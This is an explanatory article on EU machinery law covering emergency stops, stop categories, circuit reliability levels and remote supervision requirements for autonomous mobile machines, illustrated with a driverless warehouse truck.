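# Human override and emergency stop requirements for autonomous machines in product safety law

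## How EU product safety law regulates machines

Product safety law sets the conditions a product must meet before anyone may sell it. In the European Union, the conditions for machines include which stop controls a machine must have, what must happen when a person uses them, and what the machine must do when no one does. The EU has had common machinery rules since 1989. The current rules are in the Machinery Directive of 2006 (Directive 2006/42/EC), which the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace on 20 January 2027. Both laws place obligations primarily on the manufacturer. A separate directive on work equipment covers how employers use the machine afterwards.

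A driverless truck might carry pallets through a warehouse where people also work on foot, with no operator on board or walking beside it. The truck brakes when its camera-based person detector registers someone ahead. The detector is software that the manufacturer trained on images of people instead of writing rules for recognising them. If a worker crouches behind a pallet, the detector may miss them and the truck will keep moving. The worker, a colleague near an emergency stop button, a supervisor at a screen in another building, or a second safety device on the truck might then be able to stop it. EU law relies on several of these at once, and most of its requirements must be met before the truck reaches the warehouse.

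### From legal requirement to CE marking

The obligations start with the essential requirements, the binding health and safety rules in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer may put a machine on the market only if it meets them when properly installed, maintained and used, whether as intended or under reasonably foreseeable conditions. Most of the requirements specify a result and let the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the draft that became the Regulation, defended this "technology neutral" method because it leaves room for new designs. Some of the exceptions concern stopping. For example, the 2006 Directive requires a slow lift without a fully enclosed carrier to have buttons that halt the platform as soon as the user lets go. According to the European Commission's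 *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study behind the same proposal, some national authorities considered it anomalous for a technology-neutral law to prescribe a device.

A requirement binds only where the machine presents the corresponding hazard, so the manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment to find out which hazards there are. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer first determines the limits of the machine. For the truck, these are its loads, speeds and floors, and also its foreseeable misuse, such as workers riding on it or hanging a jacket over the camera. The manufacturer then identifies the hazards (a person crushed against a rack, a falling pallet), estimates how severe and how probable each injury would be, decides whether the risk needs reducing, and reduces it if so. If the truck's behaviour is designed to keep evolving after sale, the assessment must include any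 hazards of that evolution that are foreseeable at the time of sale.

Essential requirements are too general to build from, so engineers mostly work from harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited such a standard, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. Type-A standards set out principles common to all machines, type-B standards cover particular safety aspects and devices, and type-C standards cover particular kinds of machine. The European Commission counted 1,112 harmonised standards for machinery in 2021, about 330 of which were being phased out. The standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that uses a different solution must prove that it satisfies the law.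 If the standards organisations do not deliver what the Commission requested, the Commission may issue common specifications that carry the same presumption.

The next step is the conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the machine meets the requirements. For most machines, the manufacturer does this alone. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. Part B covers products ranging from band saws to devices that detect the presence of people. Manufacturers may assess these themselves only if they have followed standards or common specifications that cover every relevant requirement. Part A includes safety systems with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. For Part A products, a notified body must take part in the assessment. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for the task.

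Some notified bodies and market surveillance authorities told the European Commission that third-party assessment produces safer machines than self-assessment, while manufacturers objected to the cost. The Commission had little data on the question. Of 138 machinery products that authorities had reported to the EU's rapid alert system since 2017, 43% came from the Directive's high-risk list. But the Commission could not find out what share of such machines broke the rules or how many accidents they had caused, and the number of alerts partly depends on where inspectors chose to look. The Commission still proposed compulsory third-party assessment for the whole list. Parliament and the Council kept self-assessment for the machines on the list that are now in Part B.

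After the assessment, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and affixes the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement of compliance, although buyers sometimes mistake it for official approval. A self-assessed machine may carry the marking without any outside body having examined the machine.

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, provide an outside check later. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to keep the technical file for at least ten years and, on a reasoned request, to hand over source code or programming logic if the authority needs it to check compliance. An authority with sufficient reason to believe that the truck presents a risk must evaluate it. If the truck breaks the rules, the authority must demand correction and, if the truck is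 not corrected, restrict sales or have the trucks withdrawn or recalled. It can also act against a machine that meets every essential requirement but still proves dangerous. This power matters for a learned detector because its failures may appear only after thousands of hours in real aisles.

### The order of protective measures

A manufacturer is not free to choose among ways of reducing a risk. The Machinery Regulation fixes the order:

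1. Eliminate the hazard through the design of the machine or, if that is impossible, make the risk as small as possible.
2. Take protective measures against the risks that design cannot remove. These may be guards, which are physical barriers, or protective devices, which reduce risk by other means.
3. Tell users about the risks that remain, and about any training or protective equipment they need.

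For the truck, the manufacturer first asks whether it could be slow, light and rounded enough that a collision would hurt nobody. A truck that moves a tonne of goods at a useful speed probably can't be, so the manufacturer goes on to the second step and adds the person detector and any pressure-sensitive bumper. The warning label and the training course come last. A manufacturer takes the steps in the wrong order if it leaves the truck fast and heavy because the detector performs well, when a slower truck would have done the job, or if it relies on a sign telling workers not to crouch in the aisle.

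No detector recognises every person in every posture. The Regulation's essential requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet their objectives, the manufacturer must design the machine to approach them as far as possible. An imperfect detector therefore does not by itself keep the truck off the market, but the manufacturer must use a better one if it exists, and the demand on each new model grows as the technology improves. The rule's weakness is that neither of the Regulation's two lists of definitions includes the state of the art. In practice, much depends on what the current standards describe, and standards tend to trail behind the newest methods.

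### Which machines the Regulation covers

The Machinery Regulation defines machinery broadly: in essence, an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system other than human or animal effort, joined together for a specific application. The warehouse truck fits easily. Much else that moves on its own does not fall under the Regulation:

- motor vehicles and their trailers, motorcycles, and agricultural and forestry tractors, where EU vehicle approval law covers them
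- means of transport by air, on water and on rail, and aviation products as far as aviation law deals with the same requirements
- weapons, and machines specially designed for military or police purposes
- machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories.

The Machinery Regulation's boundaries reflect the history of EU legislation more than any principle about which machines are dangerous. A driverless lorry that leaves the warehouse yard for a public road may have much the same camera and software as the pallet truck, but its maker must comply with different law. The Regulation does cover a crane mounted on that lorry, because the exclusion for vehicles does not extend to machinery mounted on them. The exclusion for military and police machines depends on the purpose they were designed for, so an ordinary warehouse truck is still covered if an army buys it. Where a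 more specific EU law covers some of a machine's risks, that law replaces the Regulation for those risks only.

### Law in force, law adopted and law still to be written

Two more laws affect the truck because of its detector. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. It also instructed the Commission to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a binding measure that Parliament or the Council can block. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French body that follows occupational risks, this makes the Machinery Regulation the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

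| Date | Event | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2006 | Parliament and Council adopt the Machinery Directive | Has applied since 29 December 2009 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament and Council adopt the Machinery Regulation | In force, but most duties do not yet apply |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | Applies in stages |
| 27 July 2026 | AI Omnibus enters into force | In force |
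| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation applies; the Directive ends | Six weeks away |
| 2 August 2028 | Delegated acts on AI in machinery must apply by this date | Still to be written |

The rules the truck has to meet depend on when it is first placed on the market. If the manufacturer places it on the market this month, the 2006 Directive applies, and dealers may keep selling it after 20 January. A truck first placed on the market in February 2027 must meet the Regulation. From August 2028, if the Commission keeps to the timetable, new trucks with a high-risk AI system will also have to meet the added AI requirements. The Regulation applies directly and in the same words throughout the EU, whereas the Directive works through national laws, which had diverged on points such as whether software can be a safety component.

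### The missing driver

The 2006 Directive was poorly suited to driverless machines. According to the European Commission's study, it assumes that a driver or operator is responsible for the machine's movement, whether riding on the machine, walking beside it or steering it by remote control. The drafters did not consider that there might be no driver, and they set no requirements for autonomous machines. Rules that give the driver a control or a duty therefore cannot work on these machines.

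The Directive had other gaps that affected the same truck. A machine that learns in use may do things its designer did not consider in the original risk assessment, but the Directive did not require control systems to prevent unsafe results of learning. It also did not treat safety software sold on its own as a safety component, or require manufacturers to show source code to the authorities.

The Commission considered keeping the Directive's text, stating in its official guide that it covers driverless machines, and asking the standards organisations for the details. It decided against this because the people who write standards tend to settle on the narrower reading of a legal requirement, so a duty missing from the law might never appear in the standard. Keeping the text was a reasonable option, since most stakeholders in an earlier evaluation thought that the Directive coped with new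 technology to a moderate or large extent, and a law that prescribes results should remain suitable as technology changes. The Commission's argument for changing the wording is still persuasive, but few injury figures were available to support it, because nobody tracks accidents with industrial robots at EU level. How much harm the gap in the Directive had done by 2021 is unknown.

The law now combines several safeguards to make up for the absence of a driver. The oldest is an emergency stop that a person near the truck can operate. The Machinery Regulation adds a remote supervisor, who receives alerts from the truck and can send it a limited set of orders. It also requires the truck to protect people in its path without a human command, and limits how far a safety system such as the detector may change through learning. The AI Act adds human override, a person's power to disregard or reverse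 an AI system's decision, such as the detector's output that the aisle is clear. These safeguards fail in different circumstances. The emergency stop does not help a worker who cannot reach it or has not noticed the truck. The supervisor needs a working connection and has to be paying attention. The truck's own protection fails if the detector misses someone crouching behind a pallet.

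## The emergency stop requirement

An emergency stop lets a person halt a machine whatever its controller is doing, and using it takes very little knowledge. Suppose the warehouse truck collects its pallets from a powered roller conveyor. A pallet jams, the conveyor's controller keeps feeding more pallets into it, and the stack starts to lean towards a worker. The worker cannot tell whether a sensor, a program or a motor has failed, but in each case pressing a red button within reach cuts the power to the rollers.

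The best argument for requiring such a button is that it works against faults nobody foresaw. A person detector or a speed limiter protects against the hazard its designer anticipated. The button cuts the power that every driven movement of the conveyor needs, so it works whatever the cause of the fault and does not depend on the controller. This advantage grows as control software becomes harder to analyse, because engineers can say less in advance about how it may fail.

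ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops (ISO, *Safety of machinery*, 2015), requires that a single human action start the emergency stop. The designer must consider the effects of a stop during design, so that nobody has to consider them before activating it.

The argument holds only if someone is close enough to stop the machine and notices the danger in time. Stopping it must also make people safer, but some machines are more dangerous stopped than running.

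### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Section 1.2.4 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation sets out the rules on stopping. Their wording is almost the same as in the 2006 Directive, so the European Commission's non-binding *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024) still helps to explain them.

Every machine needs a normal stop control that brings it safely to a complete halt. Each workstation also needs a control that stops as much of the machine as the hazards there require. Stop controls take priority over start controls. According to the European Commission, this prevents one operator's start command from overriding another's stop and lets a stop take effect even if a start button has stuck. Once the hazardous functions have stopped, power to the actuators (the motors, cylinders and other parts that produce movement) must be cut off. The Commission says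 this prevents a later control system fault from restarting the machine.

The Regulation also allows an operational stop, which leaves the power on, as long as the control system monitors and maintains the standstill. This is because some machines stop so often that cutting the power each time would slow their work, such as a conveyor that pauses between pallets hundreds of times a shift. The monitoring is a safety-related part of the control system, because its failure could let the conveyor start unexpectedly.

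With two exceptions, manufacturers must fit a machine with one or more emergency stop devices that people can identify, see and reach quickly. The usual device is a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. The European Commission recommends a foot control or a bar where both of the operator's hands may be caught, and a wire or rope along a long conveyor. Most controls have to be outside the danger zone, but an emergency stop may be inside it, where a trapped person can use it. A button that is easy to reach is also easier to press by accident. ISO 13850 allows a protective shroud around the button, which reduces accidental presses but can make the button harder to hit in a hurry.

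When pressed, the button latches, meaning it stays engaged and maintains the stop command until someone deliberately releases it. The button must not be able to latch without giving the command, or it could look pressed while the machine kept running. Releasing it must not restart the machine; someone must then use the normal start control. Otherwise, a colleague who saw nothing wrong could restart the machine by releasing the button while the worker who had pressed it still had an arm between the rollers.

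The emergency stop must work at all times and in every operating mode. Normally, the selected mode overrides all the others, and on a machine with several control positions, using one locks out the rest. The Machinery Regulation exempts emergency stops from both rules. Technicians working in a maintenance mode with a guard open depend on this exemption, as does anyone standing beside a machine that has just switched from manual to automatic control.

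The device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. These demands can conflict, since a tall pallet may topple if the conveyor stops abruptly. Slowing the rollers over half a second may be safer. Some functions must continue, including cooling and dust extraction, which the European Commission mentions. ISO 13850 adds magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece magnetically and could drop it without power. Where necessary, the emergency stop must also trigger or permit a protective movement, such as opening the rollers to free a trapped hand.

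Where machines work together, their stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. For example, if the button on a jammed conveyor stops only the conveyor, a robot at the far end may keep stacking boxes on the jam. ISO 13850 calls the part of the installation that a button controls its span of control. Workers may hesitate to press a button with a wide span, such as one that shuts down a whole hall, but a button for a single zone is useful only if they know which zone it stops. The European Commission wants zones to be clearly defined and marked, and designed so that a running zone cannot endanger people in a stopped one.

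Under section 1.2.1, on control systems, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command, and nothing may impede the stopping of its moving parts. A program therefore may not delay the stop until the conveyor has delivered its current pallet. Section 1.2.6 repeats the rule for power failures, and the Regulation extends it to failures of the communication network, which the Directive did not mention. A spring or a reservoir of compressed air can supply the energy to complete a stop after the power fails.

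### Stop categories

The Regulation does not prescribe how to stop a motor. For that, designers use IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for the electrical equipment of machines. It defines three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the power.

| Stop category | Power to the actuators | On the conveyor | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
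| 0 | Goes off immediately | The rollers coast to a halt, or a spring-applied brake stops them | Yes |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The motor drive slows the rollers and then loses power | Yes |
| 2 | Stays on during and after the stop | The motor drive slows the rollers and keeps them still | No |

A category 2 stop suits an operational stop. It is unacceptable in an emergency because the motor still has power, and a control fault could start it while someone is reaching into the machine.

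Category 1 is often faster than category 0, because a motor that brakes under power can halt a heavy load sooner than one that coasts. The category numbers therefore do not rank stops by speed or safety. However, category 1 relies on the drive, the electronic unit that regulates the motor, to do the braking. Designers therefore cut the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the drive has slowed the motor. If the drive fails, the conveyor takes longer to stop but still loses power. Designers choose between the two categories based on the risk assessment.

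### From button to motor

A common emergency stop circuit for the conveyor has two parallel channels and works as follows:

1. The worker hits the button. The movement mechanically forces open two electrical contacts, even if one has stuck, and the latch holds the button down.
2. Each contact interrupts a small current in its own wire. The circuit treats the loss of current as the command to stop, so a broken wire has the same effect as a pressed button.
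3. A safety relay, a small device that does nothing else, detects the loss of current in either wire and switches off its outputs.
4. Those outputs had been holding closed two contactors, which are heavy switches placed one after the other in the motor's supply. Without current, springs push both of them open. Either one is enough to cut the power.
5. The motor loses power, and the rollers coast or a brake stops them.
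6. Small additional contacts report to the safety relay whether both contactors have opened. If one has welded shut, the other still stops the motor, but the relay blocks the next start until someone has repaired the fault.
7. The worker releases the button and nothing moves. Someone resets the relay and then presses the normal start button.

This is a category 0 stop. For category 1, the relay first signals the drive to brake and opens the contactors after the delay.

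The conveyor's ordinary controller plays no part in these steps. It usually receives a signal that the stop has happened, so it can keep track of the pallets, but it has no connection that could hold the contactors closed. It can send the motor a run command, but the motor runs only if the stop circuit also permits it.

The Machinery Regulation requires that faults in the control system's hardware or logic not lead to hazardous situations. It does not require a separate stop circuit, but separation is the simplest way to meet this requirement. If the same program both drove the conveyor and carried out the stop, the error that caused the danger could also disable the stop. Separation also makes the stop easier to verify. An engineer can exhaustively examine a button, a relay and two contactors, but rarely a large control program, let alone one trained on data. The manufacturer can also update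 the control program without having to verify the stop again, provided that the update does not change how fast the machine moves or how long it takes to halt.

The emergency stop can be separate from the machine's ordinary controls without being in a separate box. Many machines now use a programmable safety controller, in which specially developed and tested software replaces the relay. The stop circuit is independent only as far as the motor. It can cut the power, but a worn brake may still fail to hold.

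### How reliable the stop must be

An emergency stop may go unused for months, so a fault in it can stay hidden until somebody needs it. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related parts of control systems, grades emergency stop circuits by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For an emergency stop, a dangerous failure is one that leaves the circuit unable to stop the machine.

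| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure, in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The designer works out the required level from the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. For an emergency stop, the minimum is level c. Across 1,000 conveyors that each run for 4,000 hours a year, level c means that between 4 and 12 stop circuits fail dangerously each year. At level e, the figure is less than one every two years. A failed circuit can lead to injury only if someone needs the stop before the fault is found.

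A manual from the component maker Wieland Electric shows how the wiring affects the performance level. Its one-channel example reaches level c, and its two-channel example reaches d. Another example reaches e by also detecting cross-shorts, which occur when damaged insulation lets the wires of the two channels touch. Current can then bypass an open contact, and the second channel may no longer provide any protection.

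A rough calculation for the conveyor shows why one channel is not enough for the higher levels. Manufacturers rate a part that wears with use by its B10D value, the number of operations after which 10% of a sample have failed dangerously. The mean time to dangerous failure, in years, is

MTTFD = B10D ÷ (0.1 × operations per year).

A worked example in IDEC's *Order of actions and safety principles*, a guide from another component maker, uses a B10D of 100,000 for the stop button and an MTTFD of 243 years for the safety relay. If workers press the conveyor's button 50 times a year, its MTTFD is 100,000 ÷ 5, or 20,000 years. A contactor with a B10D of 2,000,000 that opens 5,000 times a year comes to 4,000 years. The failure rates of parts in the same channel add up:

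1/20,000 + 1/243 + 1/4,000 ≈ 1/226.

One channel fails dangerously about once in 226 years, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour. That rate would fall within performance level d, but ISO 13849-1 credits a single channel without monitoring with at most 100 years between dangerous failures. This raises the rate to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is level c. With two such channels, and self-checks that detect 99% of dangerous failures (the figure IDEC uses), the circuit can reach level e, because the stop fails only if both channels fail.

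The calculation is less reassuring than it looks, partly because the contacts for both channels depend on the same plunger. IDEC deals with this by fault exclusion, meaning that the designer assumes the mechanism will not break as long as people press it no more than a set number of times. The check that compares the two contacts also works only when somebody presses the button, so a stuck contact may go unnoticed for as long as nobody does. A regular test press is therefore worth the small wear it causes. Performance levels also do not account for obstructions, such as a stack of pallets, that keep people from reaching the button.

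### Current editions of the standards

ISO has put ISO 13850 through a periodic review and circulated a summary of the result, but its catalogue still lists the third edition, from 2015, as the published one.

IEC 60204-1 dates from 2016 and was amended in 2021. The amendment became available in European form in April 2025, according to the Estonian version, EVS's *Safety of machinery* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 April 2026 to adopt it and have until 30 April 2028 to withdraw conflicting standards. The changes are small, and none of the main ones listed in *Die neue EN 60204-1:2018/A1:2025*, a summary by the CE marking specialist IBF Solutions, concerns stopping. In August 2026, the amended standard had not yet been cited in the Official Journal, but citation was planned.

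The standard for the button itself has changed more. In February 2026, IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), numbered IEC 60947-5-5, replaced an edition from 1997. It revises the latch test and adds rules for illuminated buttons that change colour to show whether they are active. The colour matters because a worker in trouble may otherwise press the red button on an unplugged portable control panel, which has no effect.

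The current, fourth edition of ISO 13849-1 dates from 2023. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer et al., 2025) explains that edition for Germany's statutory accident insurance, with example circuits for every performance level. It also covers the Machinery Regulation's new requirements where these affect control systems.

### Exceptions and limits

The Machinery Regulation does not require an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the machine's stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures needed to deal with the risk. For example, a large fan may take a minute to stop and may break up if braked harder, so an emergency stop button would add nothing to the normal stop control. In such cases, according to the European Commission, the normal stop control must be easy to identify, see and reach, even for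 people who do not know the machine.

The fact that an autonomous machine's sensors already trigger its hardest possible braking is a weak reason for its manufacturer to rely on this exception. The Commission's guide compares the emergency stop with the normal stop control, which a person operates, and automatic braking does not protect someone the sensors have missed.

Portable machines that a person holds or guides by hand are also exempt. Releasing the handles takes the place of the emergency stop. The Regulation requires that the machine present no risk of continuing to run after the operator lets go or, if this is technically impossible, that the manufacturer take equivalent steps. The exemption is of little use to makers of autonomous machines, since these operate without anyone holding or guiding them.

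Even where the law requires an emergency stop, it must supplement other safeguards, not replace them. The stop does nothing until a danger has arisen and a person has reacted to it. The truck's manufacturer therefore cannot justify a system that detects people poorly by pointing to the button, however reliable the button's circuit is. Being able to stop the machine during an unforeseen fault is a good reason to fit a button, but the manufacturer must still deal with the faults it can foresee.

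An emergency stop does not make a machine safe to work on, because a latched button stays down only until someone releases it. ISO 13850 states that an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. A technician who climbs onto a conveyor to clear a jam needs an isolator, a switch that disconnects the machine from its energy sources. The isolator must be lockable if reconnection could endanger anyone.

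### What remains for a mobile robot

For the warehouse truck, the most important limit is in section 3.3.3 of Annex III, on the movement of mobile machinery: "Section 1.2.4 does not apply to the travelling function." The manufacturer must still normally provide an emergency stop for the truck's other functions, such as its lifting forks or a robot arm mounted on it. Section 1.2.4 does not require the same button to stop the wheels, even though travelling is the truck's most obvious hazard.

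The sentence makes sense for a machine with a driver. A driver has a brake and can steer while slowing down, and an abrupt loss of power may make a moving vehicle harder to control. Section 3.3.3 requires a main device for the driver to slow and stop the machine and, where necessary for safety, an independent emergency device in case the main one fails. In autonomous mode, nobody is there to use either device. The Machinery Regulation defines the driver and the supervisor of an autonomous machine separately, so it is at least doubtful that the driver's controls must be available to the supervisor.

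Other rules fill part of the gap:

| Rule for other functions (section 1.2.4) | Position for the truck's travel in autonomous mode |
|---|---|
| A normal stop control | No express equivalent on the truck; where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop it remotely |
| An emergency stop device within quick reach | No express equivalent; the truck must be able to slow, stop and brake safely in all permitted conditions |
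| Latching, and no restart on release | No latching rule; in automatic mode the truck may restart without human action if this does not lead to a hazardous situation |
| Stopping of linked machines | No express equivalent |

The truck must also work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. The rule in section 1.2.1 that nothing may block a stop command still applies, but it leaves open who must be able to give one. The gap in the restart rules may matter as much as the missing button. Suppose a worker halts the truck and bends down behind it to free a trapped strap. A latched button would keep an ordinary machine still, but the truck may set off again by itself if its manufacturer has judged this safe. That judgement may depend on the same detector that had already missed the worker.

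A manufacturer could conclude that the truck needs no emergency stop button for its travel. The argument for a button relies on the general duty in section 3.3.3 to ensure safe stopping and on the risk assessment. If people work on foot around the truck and its detector can miss them, a stop within their reach is an obvious and cheap way to reduce the remaining risk. In its guide, the European Commission also describes the travelling rules as additional to the general rules on stopping, although this is hard to reconcile with the wording of the Regulation. The case for a button is strong in a shared aisle and weaker in a fenced zone that people cannot enter while the truck is moving. In both settings the case depends on interpretation, whereas the requirement for a conveyor is explicit.

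In practice, most of the guidance on emergency stops comes from voluntary standards. ISO 13850 applies to all machines except those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk and those that people hold or operate by hand. It makes no exception for travel. Where a standard for a particular kind of machine differs from ISO 13850, that standard takes precedence. The standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, requires emergency stop devices on the truck and sets performance levels for functions such as braking and the detection of people. A mobile robot that is not an industrial truck may have no such product standard, in which case its manufacturer has to rely on ISO 13850 and the risk assessment.

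## Remote supervision of autonomous mobile machinery

Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine without a driver can have a remote supervisor who is responsible for it, a role that the 2006 Directive lacks. *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2020), a collection of proposals for revising the Directive, gave farm machines working in fields as an example of where rules for driverless machines were needed.

The best reason to have a supervisor is that people can handle situations nobody designed for. The truck's manufacturer can plan for a pallet in the aisle or a worker stepping out from behind a rack, but is less likely to have planned for a burst sprinkler pipe or paramedics kneeling beside a collapsed worker. A supervisor can recognise that a flooded floor is dangerous without having trained for that case, and can stop trucks that have detected nothing wrong. Unlike a worker using an emergency stop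 button, the supervisor does not have to be near the danger.

Remote supervision can also delay the response to danger. If a supervisor takes ten seconds to turn to the screen, work out what is happening and press stop, a truck travelling at 2 metres per second covers 20 metres in that time. Even with a fully attentive supervisor, remote supervision therefore suits dangers that build up over minutes better than sudden ones, such as someone stepping into the truck's path.

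### The supervisor and the remote driver

Section 3.1.1 of Annex III, in the European Union's consolidated text of the Regulation, defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions within its travel and working area "without permanent interaction of an operator". A truck can still meet this definition if it takes occasional orders from a person, but not if it relies on a person to brake for pedestrians.

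The supervisor is the person responsible for supervising such a machine. The supervisory function is "remote non permanent surveillance" by means of a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders. Someone who steers the truck by remote control is a driver instead, and different rules apply:

| | Remote driver | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for | The machine's movement | Supervising the machine in autonomous mode |
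| Controls | All those needed to operate the machine, with some exceptions | Stop, start, and move to a safe position and a safe state |
| If the connection fails | The machine must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time | The machine must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive; no time is specified |

These sections do not limit how many machines one person may supervise or specify how quickly that person must respond. Both depend largely on the employer, but the manufacturer still has to make some assumption about them in the risk assessment, because an alert does little to reduce risk if the supervisor is already dealing with alerts from thirty other trucks.

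### What section 3.2.4 requires

Autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function "where relevant", but the Regulation does not explain when that is. Italy welcomed the phrase in its comments in the Council of the EU's *Machinery Regulation* (2022), a compilation of member states' views on a draft. It took the phrase to mean that the function is not mandatory by default and that the need for it depends on a risk assessment of the particular use, the machine's size and its level of autonomy. On this view, a small robot in a fenced area that nobody enters may not need a supervisor, while a truck in a shared aisle probably does.

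Where the function exists, it must give the supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its travel and working area. For the truck, the view could include its position on a map, its speed and load, the condition of its person detector, and camera images. The manufacturer must also describe the intended travel area, working areas and danger zones in the instructions, which helps establish what the view must cover.

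Taken strictly, a "complete" view would be impossible to achieve, because no practical set of cameras shows the floor behind every pallet. But the Regulation's general principle on the state of the art allows a less strict reading. The European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) records a discussion of overhead power lines in which FEM, the European materials handling federation, said the Commission had already clarified that manufacturers should not read the power line requirement in isolation from this principle. If the same holds for supervision, the view must be as complete as current technology allows.

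The information must also alert the supervisor to "unforeseen or dangerous situations present or impending" that require intervention. This requirement is the closest in the section to the reason for having a supervisor, but it is difficult to satisfy because the truck can send an alert about an unforeseen situation only if something it measures looks abnormal. It can report that it has been stuck for a minute, that its wheels are slipping, or that it has stopped for an object it cannot classify, but not that a worker its detector has missed is crouching behind a pallet. The camera images cover more situations, but only while the supervisor is looking at them.

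The supervisor may give only three kinds of order:

- **Stop.** The supervisor halts the truck remotely.
- **Start.** The supervisor sets it going again, for example after a colleague has cleared an obstruction.
- **Move to a safe position and a safe state.** If the truck has stopped in front of a fire exit with its forks raised, the supervisor can have it pull clear and lower the load. The purpose, according to the section, is to avoid causing other risks.

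The supervisor cannot use this function to raise the truck's speed or steer it around an obstacle so that it can carry on working, and cannot use it to switch off the truck's own protection. Section 3.3 requires the control system to perform the safety functions by itself even when a supervisor has ordered an action, so a truck that detects a person in front of it must not drive off even if someone presses start. This limits the harm a supervisor's mistake can do. However, if the truck misidentifies a flapping plastic sheet as a person, the supervisor cannot overrule it, and somebody may have to walk over and remove the sheet.

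### Occasional surveillance and a function that is always active

Two parts of the text seem to contradict each other. The definition describes the surveillance as "non permanent", but section 3.2.4 requires that the machine be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active. Since the definition equates the function with the surveillance, a strict reader could conclude that the truck must stop whenever the supervisor looks away, which would leave "non permanent" with no practical meaning.

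The contradiction disappears if "active" refers to the equipment and "non permanent" to the person's attention. The device must be on and connected whenever the truck is working, but the supervisor may do other things until it alerts them. The duty to provide alerts supports this reading, because a supervisor who had to watch continuously would need them much less. The definition of autonomous mobile machinery also supports it, because it rules out a need for permanent interaction. The wording of the definition is still awkward, but this is probably what the legislators meant.

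Section 3.2.4 is less clear on whether the function counts as active when nobody is there to respond. If the warehouse runs at night and the alarm sounds in an empty office, the device is working, but the section requires the information to alert the supervisor, so an unattended screen hardly satisfies it. A manufacturer could make the truck check that someone has logged in and acknowledges a prompt every few minutes. The section does not mention such a check, and a supervisor could soon learn to acknowledge the prompt without checking on the truck.

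A lost connection raises a similar problem. Steel racking may block the truck's radio signal for two seconds, and the supervisor can't receive alerts or send orders during that time. Read strictly, the section requires the truck to stop at once. Under the remote control rules, the manufacturer can specify how long the machine may go without a signal. A short tolerance seems reasonable for a supervised truck too, because the truck has to protect people by itself during the gap, whereas a remote-controlled machine may have lost its only driver. But the Regulation does not expressly allow one. It also does not settle whether a truck that loses its connection on a loading ramp may first drive off the ramp, or whether doing so already counts as operating.

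### When the supervisor may not give orders

The conditions attached to the orders raise a more serious difficulty. The manufacturer must design the function to allow "those actions" only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. This is sensible for starting and moving a truck, because a supervisor who cannot see it might set it in motion while a technician is lying underneath.

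But "those actions" include stopping. Suppose the truck's camera fails and a worker phones the supervisor to say that the truck is pushing over a rack. Read literally, the section requires a design that prevents the supervisor from sending the stop order. The same applies when the person detector has failed, which is when people near the truck most need somebody to stop it. The literal text therefore removes the supervisor's stop in two predictable failures, even though the supervisor's main advantage is being able to deal with unexpected ones.

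A supervisor whose screen is blank should generally still be allowed to stop the truck, since a truck with a failed person detector is usually more dangerous moving than standing still. There is a case for restricting even the stop in particular places, because the truck may have better information than the supervisor. Without a view, the supervisor might halt it on a slope, across an escape route or with its forks pressing against someone.

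### How the wording came about

The condition dates from the Commission's proposal of April 2021. Parliament and the Council changed much of the text around it, but not the condition itself:

| Point | Commission's draft, April 2021 | Adopted text, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Person watching | A driver, defined to include a remote supervisor | A supervisor, defined separately |
| Supervisory function | Required for all autonomous mobile machinery | Required "where relevant" |
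| Type of surveillance | Not defined | "Non permanent" |
| Permitted orders | Stop and start | Stop, start, and move to a safe position and a safe state |
| Conditions for giving orders | The person can see the machine's movement and working area; protective devices are operational | The same |
| If the function is not active | The machine must not be able to operate | The same |

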